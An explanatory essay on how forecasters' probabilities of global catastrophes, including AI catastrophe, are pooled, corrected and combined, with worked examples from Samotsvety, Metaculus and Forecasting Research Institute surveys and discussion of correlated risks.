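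The absence of past disasters can also mislead. If asteroids of a given size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no such impact. Beard and colleagues cite a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to include near misses, such as asteroids that passed close by, because they are more common and still carry information about the hazard. Extinction is also a problem because nobody would be around to record it, so survivors would see the same history whether the risk had been low or they had been lucky.

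According to titotal, there are too few deaths from AI to fit a reliable curve, and even a good curve would describe today's systems, whereas people mostly worry about later ones. Estimates therefore depend on judgement, which can easily be wrong by a large factor when the probability is small. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is between ten thousand and a billion, but there is no similar lower limit for a small probability. Trying to be modest doesn't help much. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to go below 5% for a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, which is about 700 times the scientific estimate of 0.007%.

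### Pooling several people's answers

Six of Samotsvety's seven forecasters answered its question about AI killing more than a million people in a year, giving 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. Three common rules for pooling these answers give three different probabilities.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 17.3% |
| Median | The middle answer, or halfway between the middle two | 13% |
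| Geometric mean of odds | O / (1 + O), where O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and o = p / (1 − p) | 9.7% |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The six answers, in the order above, become odds of 0.111, 0.010, 0.667, 0.190, 0.020 and 0.538. Their product is about 0.0000016, and the sixth root of that is 0.108. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.108/1.108, or 9.7%.

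The arithmetic mean is the right choice for a reader who believes that one of the six forecasters is correct but doesn't know which. For that reader, the risk has a one in six chance of being 40%, a one in six chance of being 1%, and so on, so the overall probability is the average of the six forecasts. A planner who cares about expected deaths may prefer the mean for the same reason. However, one careless high answer can dominate the mean. If a seventh person had answered 90% without thinking, it would have risen to 28%.

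A careless answer barely changes the median, which is a good reason to use it in large surveys. But the median doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle, and multiplying medians can give a misleading result. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it causes extinction if it arrives at 90%, 10% and 50% respectively. Both medians are 50%, which multiply to 25%. But the three people's own forecasts of extinction from superintelligence are 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%. Beard and colleagues also cite Alexey Turchin's argument that the median is sometimes the wrong summary for safety purposes, because people preparing for dangerous AI should plan around the earliest date it could arrive.

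The geometric mean of odds responds consistently to new evidence. If a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds also double, which isn't generally true when the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is used. The pooled chances of an event happening and not happening also add up to 100%. With a geometric mean of probabilities, they don't. For the six answers, that method gives 8.7% for the disaster and 81.2% for no disaster, about 10% short. Samotsvety labels its AI figure a geometric mean of probabilities, but the published 9.7% matches the geometric mean of odds, which the group's introduction describes.

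The drawback of using odds is that very low answers have a lot of influence. If the forecaster who answered 1% had answered 0.01%, the geometric mean of odds would have halved to 4.8%, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 17.3% to 17.2% and the median would have stayed at 13%. A single answer of zero would make the pooled probability zero, whatever the other answers were.

When forecasters roughly agree, the rule used to combine their answers hardly matters. Answers of 30% and 60% have an arithmetic mean of 45% and a geometric mean of odds of 44.5%. But titotal describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean of those extremes is 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about one in a million. Anyone who combines answers this far apart into a single figure is in effect deciding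 how much weight to give each extreme.

An analyst can also publish the experts' disagreement. In *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, Kantor (2019) asks each expert for a low, a middle and a high value, turns each expert's values into a curve and averages the curves. In his example with six imaginary experts, the combined curve keeps several separate peaks, so a reader can see there is no consensus. Samotsvety's single figure of 9.7% doesn't show how far apart its six answers were. A similar graph of them would show two very low answers (1% and 2%), two in the middle (10% and 16%) and two high ones (35% and 40%).

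Some experts' answers can be given more weight than others. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers are known or easy to find out, and those who do well get more weight. Beard and colleagues report that this has outperformed simple averaging in several studies, but they doubt that it suits forecasting extinction, because no test question is similar enough to an unprecedented event. Another method is to ask experts the same question again later and give more weight to those whose answers stay the same. This can penalise people who changed their minds for good reasons.

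### Shared evidence and extremizing

All three rules produce an average, so the result never lies outside the range of the individual answers, even when it should. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, see separate pieces of evidence and each arrive at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. Someone who saw both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both forecasters had instead read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%.

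Extremizing is an attempt to correct for this by pushing the pooled figure away from 50%. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1:

O* = O^d

When forecasters share all their evidence, d should be 1, which changes nothing. When two forecasters share none and both began at 50%, d should be 2, as in the example. Real groups are in between, so the analyst must estimate d from past questions or choose it by judgement. Beard and colleagues cite research suggesting that a related approach, giving extra weight to outlying opinions, can do better than a simple average.

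The formula can go badly wrong for rare events, because it assumes that people with no evidence would say 50%. With d = 1.5, it lowers Samotsvety's 9.7% to 3.4%. But if all six forecasters started from 2% and separate evidence then raised their estimates, the correction should push the pooled figure away from 2%. The corrected odds would be B × (O/B)^d, where B is the starting odds and O is the pooled odds, and with the same d this gives a probability of about 20%. Whether extremizing raises or lowers the estimate depends on the starting point, and there is no agreed starting point for AI.

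There is also little reason to think that Samotsvety's forecasters had separate evidence. They belong to one group, which had published forecasts on AI before, and their comments refer to the same public forecasts on Metaculus. If they mostly knew the same facts, the gap between 1% and 40% comes from how they interpreted those facts. Averaging the six answers then doesn't combine separate evidence, so extremizing the average would be a mistake.

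Adding more people doesn't solve the problem if they all learn from one another. In titotal's example, a prominent thinker guesses 5% for some new danger, others stay close to that number, and 5% becomes the moderate view. Kantor makes a similar point with an old joke about asking 1,000 people to estimate the size of the emperor's nose. Their average may be statistically very precise even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

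### Percentages and odds

The answer format can affect the result more than any pooling rule. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament, in a report quoted by titotal. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and of extinction caused by AI at 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

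titotal attributes this mainly to anchoring, and thinks it could work in both directions. People usually meet odds of "1 in X" when they hear about lotteries and lightning, so the format brings very small chances to mind. They usually meet percentages between 1 and 100, so being asked for a percentage may discourage them from going below 1%. But the follow-up changed the examples as well as the format, which means that the experiment can't show how much each contributed. To separate them, researchers would have to show some people rare examples and ask for percentages, and show others common examples and ask for odds.

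At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a huge factor. The lower one looks implausible, since Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes alone at about 1 in 10,000 over a century. But 5% may also be wrong, because a respondent who meant "very unlikely" might have chosen it simply as a small percentage. The respondents were members of the public, so the experiment can't show how far the experts' or superforecasters' medians would have moved. The institute has since listed better ways of asking about low probabilities among its research aims, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

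*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that readers may find frequencies more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because some readers think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500, since 700 is the larger number. Stating every risk as a number of chances in a million would avoid this.

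### When the calculation may be wrong

Very small probabilities that come from calculations have another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really a conditional forecast, since it gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. The full probability is then

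P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates the chance of a disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's total probability is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

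Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high and the science is well developed. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

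Their main examples are particle accelerators, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the risk from a collider at Brookhaven in the United States was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

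Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But when the calculated figure is one in a billion, nearly every alternative is higher. The same reasoning should lower an estimate of 99% and has little effect on one of 10%. They also address the objection that no safety case could ever be good enough, because every argument might be flawed. They answer that independent arguments help, because if one fails, another may still hold. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, for example, gave three separate reasons not to fear black holes.

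Another objection is that the method would make every action unacceptable, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can rule out disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept reported figures at face value, the 10% chance that they are right is enough to raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

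The hardest number to defend is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. A reader who puts it at one in a billion gets one in a billion back from the formula. The frequency of errors in science doesn't determine this number, because most errors have nothing to do with whether the world will end. In the Brookhaven case, Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit, although it depended on extra assumptions about how planets form. The formula is most useful for showing how confident someone must be to accept a tiny figure. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculated that if the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths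 below 1,000.

Most published estimates of AI risk are too high for this correction to matter much, but it could matter for the lowest ones. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. If there were a 1% chance that their view of AI was badly mistaken, and a 1% chance of extinction by 2030 in that case, the probability would be at least 0.01%, a hundred times their figure. Their estimate was a judgement, though, so it should already have included their doubts about their own reasoning.

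## How are separate risks combined into one total?

Researchers can estimate the risk of each kind of catastrophe separately and combine the results into a total, or they can estimate the risk of any catastrophe and then divide that figure among the causes. Someone whose beliefs were consistent would get the same total both ways. Real forecasts often don't match, partly because people judge a list of dangers differently from a single total, and partly because the numbers are easy to combine incorrectly.

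### Combining separate causes

The simplest case is a set of independent risks, where the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of any other. The chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one, so the total risk T is

T = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of each catastrophe and Π means that the terms for all the catastrophes are multiplied together. For two risks this works out as p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The last term corrects for futures in which both catastrophes happen, which plain addition would count twice.

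This correction is small when the risks are small. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave median forecasts of 4% for nuclear catastrophe and 2.13% for AI catastrophe by 2100. These add up to 6.13%, while the formula gives 6.04%. For two risks of 50%, addition gives 100%, while the formula gives 75%.

Many catastrophes affect one another's chances, so the formula is only a starting point. But the total always lies within these limits, however the risks are related:

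largest pᵢ ≤ T ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The total is the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens. It can't be lower than the largest single risk, and it equals that risk if the other catastrophes only ever happen alongside the most likely one. It also can't be higher than the sum of the risks, or than 100% if the sum is above that. It equals the sum only if no two of the catastrophes can both happen.

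These limits can be very far apart. Samotsvety's table gives the chance that each of 16 calamities kills more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. A world war is a kind of war, so its 12% should be left out. The other 15 rows add up to about 86%, and the largest is war, at 23%, so the chance of at least one calamity is between 23% and 86%. If the rows were independent, it would be about 61%, and war, natural pandemics, AI and "the unexpected" would give 57% on their own. The other 11 rows would add only about 4 percentage points.

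The sum, 0.86 here, is also the number of rows that should come true on average. One of the forecasters noted that the rows above "the unexpected" implied an expected value of about one. That doesn't make a calamity nearly certain, because an average of 0.86 could come from an 86% chance of exactly one calamity or from a 23% chance of a decade in which between three and four of the rows come true on average.

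### Double counting

Samotsvety let an event count under every heading it fitted, so a US civil war would count under both its own heading and war. The group also listed subjects it hadn't had the energy to forecast, including nuclear war and large regional conflicts, and counted these as "unexpected", although they are wars too. Leaving out the US civil war row barely changes the total, because that row is under 1%, but the overlap between AI and war is much larger.

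One forecaster's notes show how large it might be. The comments on war and on AI both start from a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, so they probably come from the same person. With superintelligence, this forecaster gave a 60% chance of a war that kills a million people in a year and a 70% chance of AI doing so. Without it, the figures were 25% and 20%. Each overall forecast is about 40%, so they add up to 80%.

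That sum is too high. The chance of at least one of the two calamities is between 70% and 100% with superintelligence, and between 25% and 45% without it. Weighting these limits by the 40% chance of superintelligence and the 60% chance of none puts the total between 43% and 67%. The forecaster meant the AI figure to include wars fought with AI, so the total is probably in the lower part of that range.

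In a Delphi study of AI risks by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. In a footnote, the researchers warn readers not to conclude that the experts think at least one catastrophe is very likely, because the survey didn't ask for this probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. The study therefore doesn't support the 85% chance of at least one catastrophe that results from treating the 18 risks as independent and giving each a chance of exactly 10% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

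The categories also overlap. The list of 24 places each documented risk under the most relevant heading, but it does not treat the headings as mutually exclusive. Suppose a company rushes out an unsafe model to beat a rival, and criminals use it for a cyberattack that costs $100 billion. That event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts also rated only the risks in their own areas of expertise, so the 18 figures come from different groups of people. The limits on the total are too far apart to help much. The lower one is 21.5%, the highest estimate for a single risk, and the upper one is 100%, since 18 risks of 10% add up to 180%.

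### Dividing a total among causes

Metaculus' Ragnarök questions start from the total risk of a global catastrophe. On Tamay's question about a 10% fall in the human population before 2100, the community's forecast is 35%. Other questions in the series ask whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a particular cause. Multiplying the forecast on each of these questions by 35% gives a probability of a catastrophe from that cause.

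| Cause | Share if a catastrophe occurs | Implied probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 8.8% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 7.7% |
| "Other risks" | 20.6% | 7.2% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 3.5% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 3.2% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 1.1% |

The shares in the table add up to about 90%. The series also covers biotechnology, which would have to make up the remaining 10% if every catastrophe had exactly one cause. The forecast for biotechnology may not be 10%, however, because different people answer each question. On Metaculus, 468 people forecast AI's share, but only 33 forecast the share of "other risks".

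A forecast that starts from the total includes causes nobody has thought of, but any mistake in the total affects every row. The range around the 35% in Tamay's question is 10% to 60%, so with the same 25% share, the probability of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 2.5% to 15%.

More than one catastrophe could also happen by 2100. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the Ragnarök questions, gives the example of a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 followed by a bioengineered one in 2060. If people answer the question about AI's share with the first catastrophe in mind, the 8.8% in the table is the chance that AI causes the first one. The chance that AI causes any catastrophe by 2100 would be higher, because it also includes futures in which AI causes a later one.

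Comparing a total with the sum of its listed causes can be a poor way to estimate the risk from unknown causes. Another reader of the same post saw that both came to about 14% and asked whether this meant that forecasters saw little room for anything else. Someone replied that the comparison was weak because different people had answered the different questions. Also, if more than one of the listed causes can happen, their combined risk is less than their sum, so a total equal to the sum still leaves some room for unknown causes. A total twice the sum would be better evidence that forecasters were worried about something not on the list.

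### Why medians do not add up

According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median answer to the tournament's separate question on total risk was a 9.05% chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes add up to 7.98%, or combine to 7.8% if the risks are independent. If one person with consistent beliefs gave a total above the sum, it would have to include some risk from unlisted causes, but a group's median total may be higher only because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians.

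Suppose three forecasters give the following probabilities, and each thinks that the two catastrophes can't both happen.

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| B | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| C | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 7% |

The medians for the two causes add up to 4%, but the median total is 7%, even though no forecaster made a mistake or included a third cause. The sum of the medians can also be higher than the median total. Suppose three forecasters gave AI 4%, 1% and 4%, and nuclear war 1%, 4% and 4%. Both medians would be 4%, which add up to 8%, but the forecasters' own totals would be 5%, 5% and 8%, with a median of 5%.

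Arithmetic means don't have this problem as long as the same people answer every question, because the average of their totals equals the total of the averages for each risk. The geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used, does have it. If one forecaster gives AI 1% and war 40%, another gives AI 40% and war 1%, and the two calamities can't both happen, then both forecasters think the total risk is 41%. Pooling their forecasts separately for each risk gives 7.6% for each, which adds up to only 15%. The limits of 23% and 86% for Samotsvety's table therefore apply to someone who accepts the pooled figure in every row. The group might have given a total outside those limits if asked for one.

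The gap in the tournament has other possible explanations. Not everyone answered the separate survey on pathogens, so the medians come from somewhat different sets of people. The gap is also much larger for extinction by 2100, where the superforecasters' medians for separate causes add up to about 0.47% but their median for any cause was 1%. Some participants may have picked 1% simply because it was a small, round number.

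The gap is even larger for 2050. The medians for AI, nuclear weapons and non-biological natural causes add up to 0.041%, compared with 0.3% for extinction from any cause. The organisers published no biological figure for 2050, but the one for 2100 is 0.012%. Even if all of that risk came before 2050, the causes would add up to about 0.053%, less than a fifth of the stated total. The rest could be due to unlisted causes, rounding or the fact that medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. To find out, an analyst would have to compare each participant's total with the sum of their answers for the separate causes.

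### The risk that is left after AI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth LEAP wave, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress. Subtracting the first from the second gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe from causes other than AI, but only if AI and non-AI catastrophes can't both happen.

If they are independent, the chance of no catastrophe (85%) is the chance of no AI catastrophe (90%) multiplied by the chance of no other catastrophe. The chance of another catastrophe is then

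1 − 0.85 / 0.90 = 5.6%

It could be as high as 15% if an AI catastrophe happens only in futures that also have another kind of catastrophe. All these calculations treat the two medians as one person's beliefs, so they only illustrate what the panel thinks.

The institute avoided part of this problem by calculating AI's share of the risk for each respondent separately. The median share was 67% with rapid progress. Dividing the median for AI by the median total also gives 67%, but that is a coincidence. If three people put AI risk at 1%, 4% and 9%, and total risk at 2%, 20% and 10%, then AI's share is 50%, 20% and 90%, with a median of 50%. Dividing the median AI risk of 4% by the median total of 10% gives 40%.

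The median share describes how a typical respondent divides up the risk, whatever level of risk that person expects, whereas the ratio of medians compares two figures that may come from different people. For the same reason, dividing the median AI risk by the median share doesn't reliably give the median total. With slow progress, the median AI risk by 2100 was 2% and the median share was about 30%. Dividing 2% by 30% gives 6.7%, but the median total might be quite different.

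### How the list changes the answer

People tend to think a danger is more likely when it is divided into more categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, such as battery, fuel or ignition problems, and asked how often each would be to blame. When one branch was split into two, people gave the two together a larger share of the failures than others had given the single branch.

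The researchers also removed some branches from the diagram. Those problems then belonged under "all other problems", so the estimate for that heading should have risen by the amount people had given to the missing branches. It rose by much less, because people largely failed to consider causes the diagram left out. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed an explanation in *Support Theory*. In their account, people judge how likely A is compared with B according to how much evidence comes to mind for each description:

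P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here, s is the strength of the evidence, or "support", for a description. A specific description brings to mind possibilities that a general one doesn't. People may therefore give "death from natural causes" a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they would give separately to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, even though both cover the same deaths.

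If forecasters of catastrophe behave similarly, a longer list will produce a higher sum even when it covers the same dangers. A forecaster might give "biological catastrophe" 2%, but give engineered diseases, natural diseases and laboratory accidents 1% each, for a total of 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated some of the tournament's biological figures by adding separate predictions for state and non-state use of biological weapons. That could overstate the risk if splitting the question raised people's answers, and it would count futures with both kinds of attack twice.

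The tournament's median forecasts for the total were higher than the sums of the medians for separate causes, which isn't the pattern support theory would predict. But this isn't a good test of the theory, because the medians for the parts need not sum to the median for the total, and the list of causes was incomplete. A better experiment would randomly assign some forecasters to estimate the risk under a single heading and others to estimate its parts, then compare the totals.

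Samotsvety tried to allow for missing causes by including "the unexpected" as a separate row. One forecaster first thought that something not on the list was extremely likely to kill more than a million people in a year, but lowered the estimate after checking the World Health Organization's top ten causes of death and finding that few things kill that many people, and that those that do are diseases. The forecaster also suggested counting how many past catastrophes would have been surprises at the time, which would at least give a base rate.

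Samotsvety's final figure of 21% and the Metaculus figure of 20.6% for "other risks" measure different things, although they are nearly equal. Samotsvety's figure is the probability of an unlisted calamity within ten years. The Metaculus figure is the share of future catastrophes that have some other cause, and multiplying it by the 35% chance of a catastrophe gives a probability of only about 7%. The two "other" categories also cover different risks, because each excludes the risks named on its own list.

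### When one disaster has several causes

Forecasters also have to decide what it means for a disaster to be "caused by AI". The 2022 tournament used a "but-for" test in its question on nuclear catastrophe. Nuclear weapons counted as a cause if the deaths would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the weapons' substantial involvement in the year before, so deaths in a nuclear winter would count as well as those from the explosions. Under this test, a disaster can have several causes. If an AI system's error leads a government to launch nuclear weapons, the AI and the weapons are both causes, because the deaths would not have happened if either had been absent.

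Question writers could instead ask forecasters to count each disaster only under its main cause, or to divide it equally among its causes. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI alone, a 3% chance of one caused by nuclear weapons alone, and a 3% chance of a nuclear war that would not have happened without AI. If at most one of these can happen, the total risk is 10%.

| Rule | AI | Nuclear weapons | Sum |
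|---|---|---|---|
| Count every necessary cause | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Count only the weapon that did the killing | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Divide mixed cases equally | 5.5% | 4.5% | 10% |

AI's share of the total risk is 70% under the first rule, 40% under the second and 55% under the third, although the expectations about the future are the same under all three. Forecasters who disagree about AI's share may only be using different rules. The LEAP survey asked about catastrophes "directly caused" by AI, but forecasters could still disagree about what counts as direct. In Samotsvety's study, one forecaster assumed that wars fought with AI would count under AI, while another wasn't sure whether a war caused by AI should count there. The 10% for AI may therefore be an average of forecasts about different events.

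For a government deciding what to prevent, the most useful measure may be how far the total risk would fall if it removed one cause. In the example above, removing AI would lower the total by 7 percentage points and removing nuclear weapons would lower it by 6. These add up to more than the total of 10 because removing either cause would prevent the mixed disasters, so a planner can't add the two benefits together.

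Separate disasters that fall in the same period have the opposite effect. If the 15 rows of Samotsvety's table were independent, removing the 10% risk from AI would lower the total by only 4 points, from about 61% to 57%. In many of the futures with an AI calamity, a war or pandemic would also have killed a million people in a single year, so the decade would still contain a calamity. The reductions from removing each row on its own add up to 41 points. The other 20 points of the 61% come from futures with two or more calamities, where removing one still leaves another.

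That doesn't make preventing the AI calamity less worthwhile, since it would still save at least a million lives. The total only measures the chance that something terrible happens, not how many terrible things happen or how bad they are. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* says that comparing risks by their contribution to the total works when they differ only in probability. It calls that a reasonable assumption for most existential catastrophes, because the differences between them would be much smaller than the loss of humanity's whole future. An exception would be a catastrophe that also caused enormous suffering.

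The assumption is much weaker for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, since these range from killing one person in ten to killing everyone. Based on the superforecasters' medians in Hadshar, AI accounts for about 24% of the total risk of catastrophe by 2100, but 38% of the total risk of extinction. A planner who cares mainly about preventing extinction would therefore give AI a larger share of the budget than one who counts every catastrophe equally, even if they agree on all the probabilities and think the risks would cost the same to reduce.

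## What changes when the risks are correlated?

Two risks are correlated if one happening changes the probability of the other. They may be correlated because they share a cause. Hostility between great powers makes nuclear war more likely and also pushes governments to build military AI in a hurry. War has driven computing before. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and scientists soon used it for work on nuclear weapons.

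Risks can also be correlated because one disaster triggers another. A war that destroys hospitals and drives people into crowded camps makes an epidemic more likely, so preventing the war also lowers the risk of an epidemic. If two disasters only share a cause, preventing one may not make the other less likely. For example, a treaty that abolished nuclear weapons but left the hostility between rival countries in place might do little to slow a race to build military AI.

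Forecasters' beliefs are correlated if those who rate one risk high also tend to rate others high. This doesn't show that the risks themselves are correlated, for example that a war would make an epidemic more likely.

### Five risks in a calm or turbulent world

If five independent kinds of catastrophe each have a 10% chance of happening this century, the chance of at least one is 41%, and the chance of two or more is 8%.

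Now let the world have a 20% chance of being turbulent, perhaps because the great powers are hostile to one another. Each catastrophe has a 34% chance in a turbulent world and a 4% chance in a calm one. The overall chance of each is still 10%, because 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.10. The catastrophes are independent within each kind of world, so an analyst can use the ordinary formula for the turbulent and calm worlds separately and weight the results:

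0.2 × (1 − 0.66⁵) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.96⁵) = 0.32

| Number of catastrophes | Independent | Calm or turbulent world |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 68% |
| Exactly one | 33% | 20% |
| Two | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Three | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Four | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 0.09% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe has fallen from 41% to 32%, but the chance of two or more has risen from 8% to 12%, and the chance of all five is about 90 times as high. The first can fall while the others rise because the average number of catastrophes hasn't changed. A thousand such centuries would have about 500 catastrophes either way. If the risks were independent, those catastrophes would be spread over about 410 centuries. With turbulence they are concentrated in about 320, so more centuries have none, and those that have any have more on average.

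A first catastrophe is evidence that the world is turbulent, which makes the others more likely. The probability of a turbulent world rises from 20% to 68%, and the probability of each of the other catastrophes rises from 10% to 24%.

Correlation lowers the total here only because each risk stayed at 10%. If an analyst had estimated every risk at 4% by studying calm periods, the formula for independent risks would give a total of 18%, and allowing for turbulence would raise it to 32%. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the separate estimates already include turbulent periods before correcting a total for correlation.

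### When one disaster triggers another

In a cascade, one disaster makes another more likely, which makes bad futures worse without adding to their number. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great war, and the chance of a terrible epidemic is 5% without the war and 30% after it. The overall chance of the epidemic is then 7.5%, and the chance of both disasters is 3%. The chance of at least one is 14.5%, the same as if war had no effect on epidemics, because every additional epidemic comes in a future where the war has already happened.

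The total does rise if the trigger is too small to count as a catastrophe itself. The EA Forum's entry on *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might increase international tensions and so set off an AI race. A forecaster who considers only the direct harm from climate change would miss this risk.

Correlation may matter most for extinction, because a species that can survive one threat may be wiped out by several. Poaching and habitat loss together threaten rhinos, for example. A nuclear war might leave human survivors only in New Zealand, where a pandemic and a series of natural disasters could then kill them. In the five-risk example, turbulence makes three or more catastrophes about five times as likely, which could easily outweigh the fall in the chance of at least one catastrophe.

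### Risks that exclude one another

Two risks are negatively correlated when one makes the other less likely. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers the possibility that advanced AI will lead to technologies or strategies that end the threat of biological weapons. If so, speeding up biology could be a mistake, because terrorists might get the weapons before the defence existed.

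If the individual risks stay the same, negative correlation between them raises the chance of at least one catastrophe. If no two of the five 10% risks could happen in the same century, that chance would be 50%.

Extinction is an extreme case, because humanity can die out only once. Suppose two independent dangers would each have a 50% chance of causing extinction by 2100 on its own, and either is equally likely to strike first. The total risk is then 75%, and each danger accounts for 37.5%. Removing one lowers the total only to 50%, because the people it would have killed are now exposed to the other. The probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 may therefore be lower than it would be if AI were the only danger. The difference is tiny when the risks are a few per cent or less, as most forecasters estimate.

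Sometimes people know that two dangers can't both be real. Miller, in *When two existential risks are better than one*, discusses hostile AI and the "great filter", a supposed barrier that stops nearly all life from spreading through space, which would explain why nobody has seen any aliens. A hostile AI would probably spread through space itself after destroying its makers, so it is a poor candidate for the filter. Miller argues that people should perhaps be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both dangers than with convincing evidence for only one.

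An example with invented numbers shows how this could be right. Suppose each danger has a 10% chance of being real, and they can't both be. There is a 90% chance that researchers' methods are sound and identify any real danger correctly. Otherwise the methods are worthless, and whether researchers warn about each danger is a separate coin toss. If researchers warn about only one danger, the chance that either danger is real is about 83%. If they warn about both, their methods must be worthless, and the chance is the original 20%.

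### Ord on combined risks and risk factors

In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord points out that the benefit of reducing a risk depends on how large the others are. For two independent risks, r₁ and r₂, lowering r₁ by Δ lowers the total risk by (1 − r₂) × Δ. With risks of 90% and 10%, the total is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by 1 percentage point, while removing the larger one lowers it by 81. The larger risk is nine times as big, but removing it does 81 times as much good, because people saved from the smaller risk will probably fall victim to the larger one.

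In a discussion of work by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths on a similar effect, Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and said that Ord also notes this in his appendix. A reader replied that even 10% is low enough for the difference to be small. With two independent risks of 10%, removing either one lowers the total from 19% to 10%, a drop of 9 points, which is close to the full 10.

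Ord also borrows the idea of a risk factor from public health, where a poor diet, for example, is a risk factor for several diseases. A risk factor for existential catastrophe makes such a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord's main example is war between great powers. An analyst can measure a factor's importance by comparing the total risk as things stand with what it would be if the factor were as low as possible.

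In the five-risk example, turbulence is a risk factor. Removing it would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe by about 14 points, from 32% to 18%. Removing any one of the five catastrophes would lower that chance by only 4 points. Yet turbulence wouldn't appear on a list of catastrophes, so a government that divided its budget among the listed items might spend nothing on reducing turbulence.

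### What an analyst must supply

The most complete way to describe dependence is to give a probability for every combination of events. Five events have 32 possible combinations, so an analyst would need to supply 31 probabilities, and the last follows because they add up to 100%. For the 24 AI risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the analyst would need to supply more than 16 million.

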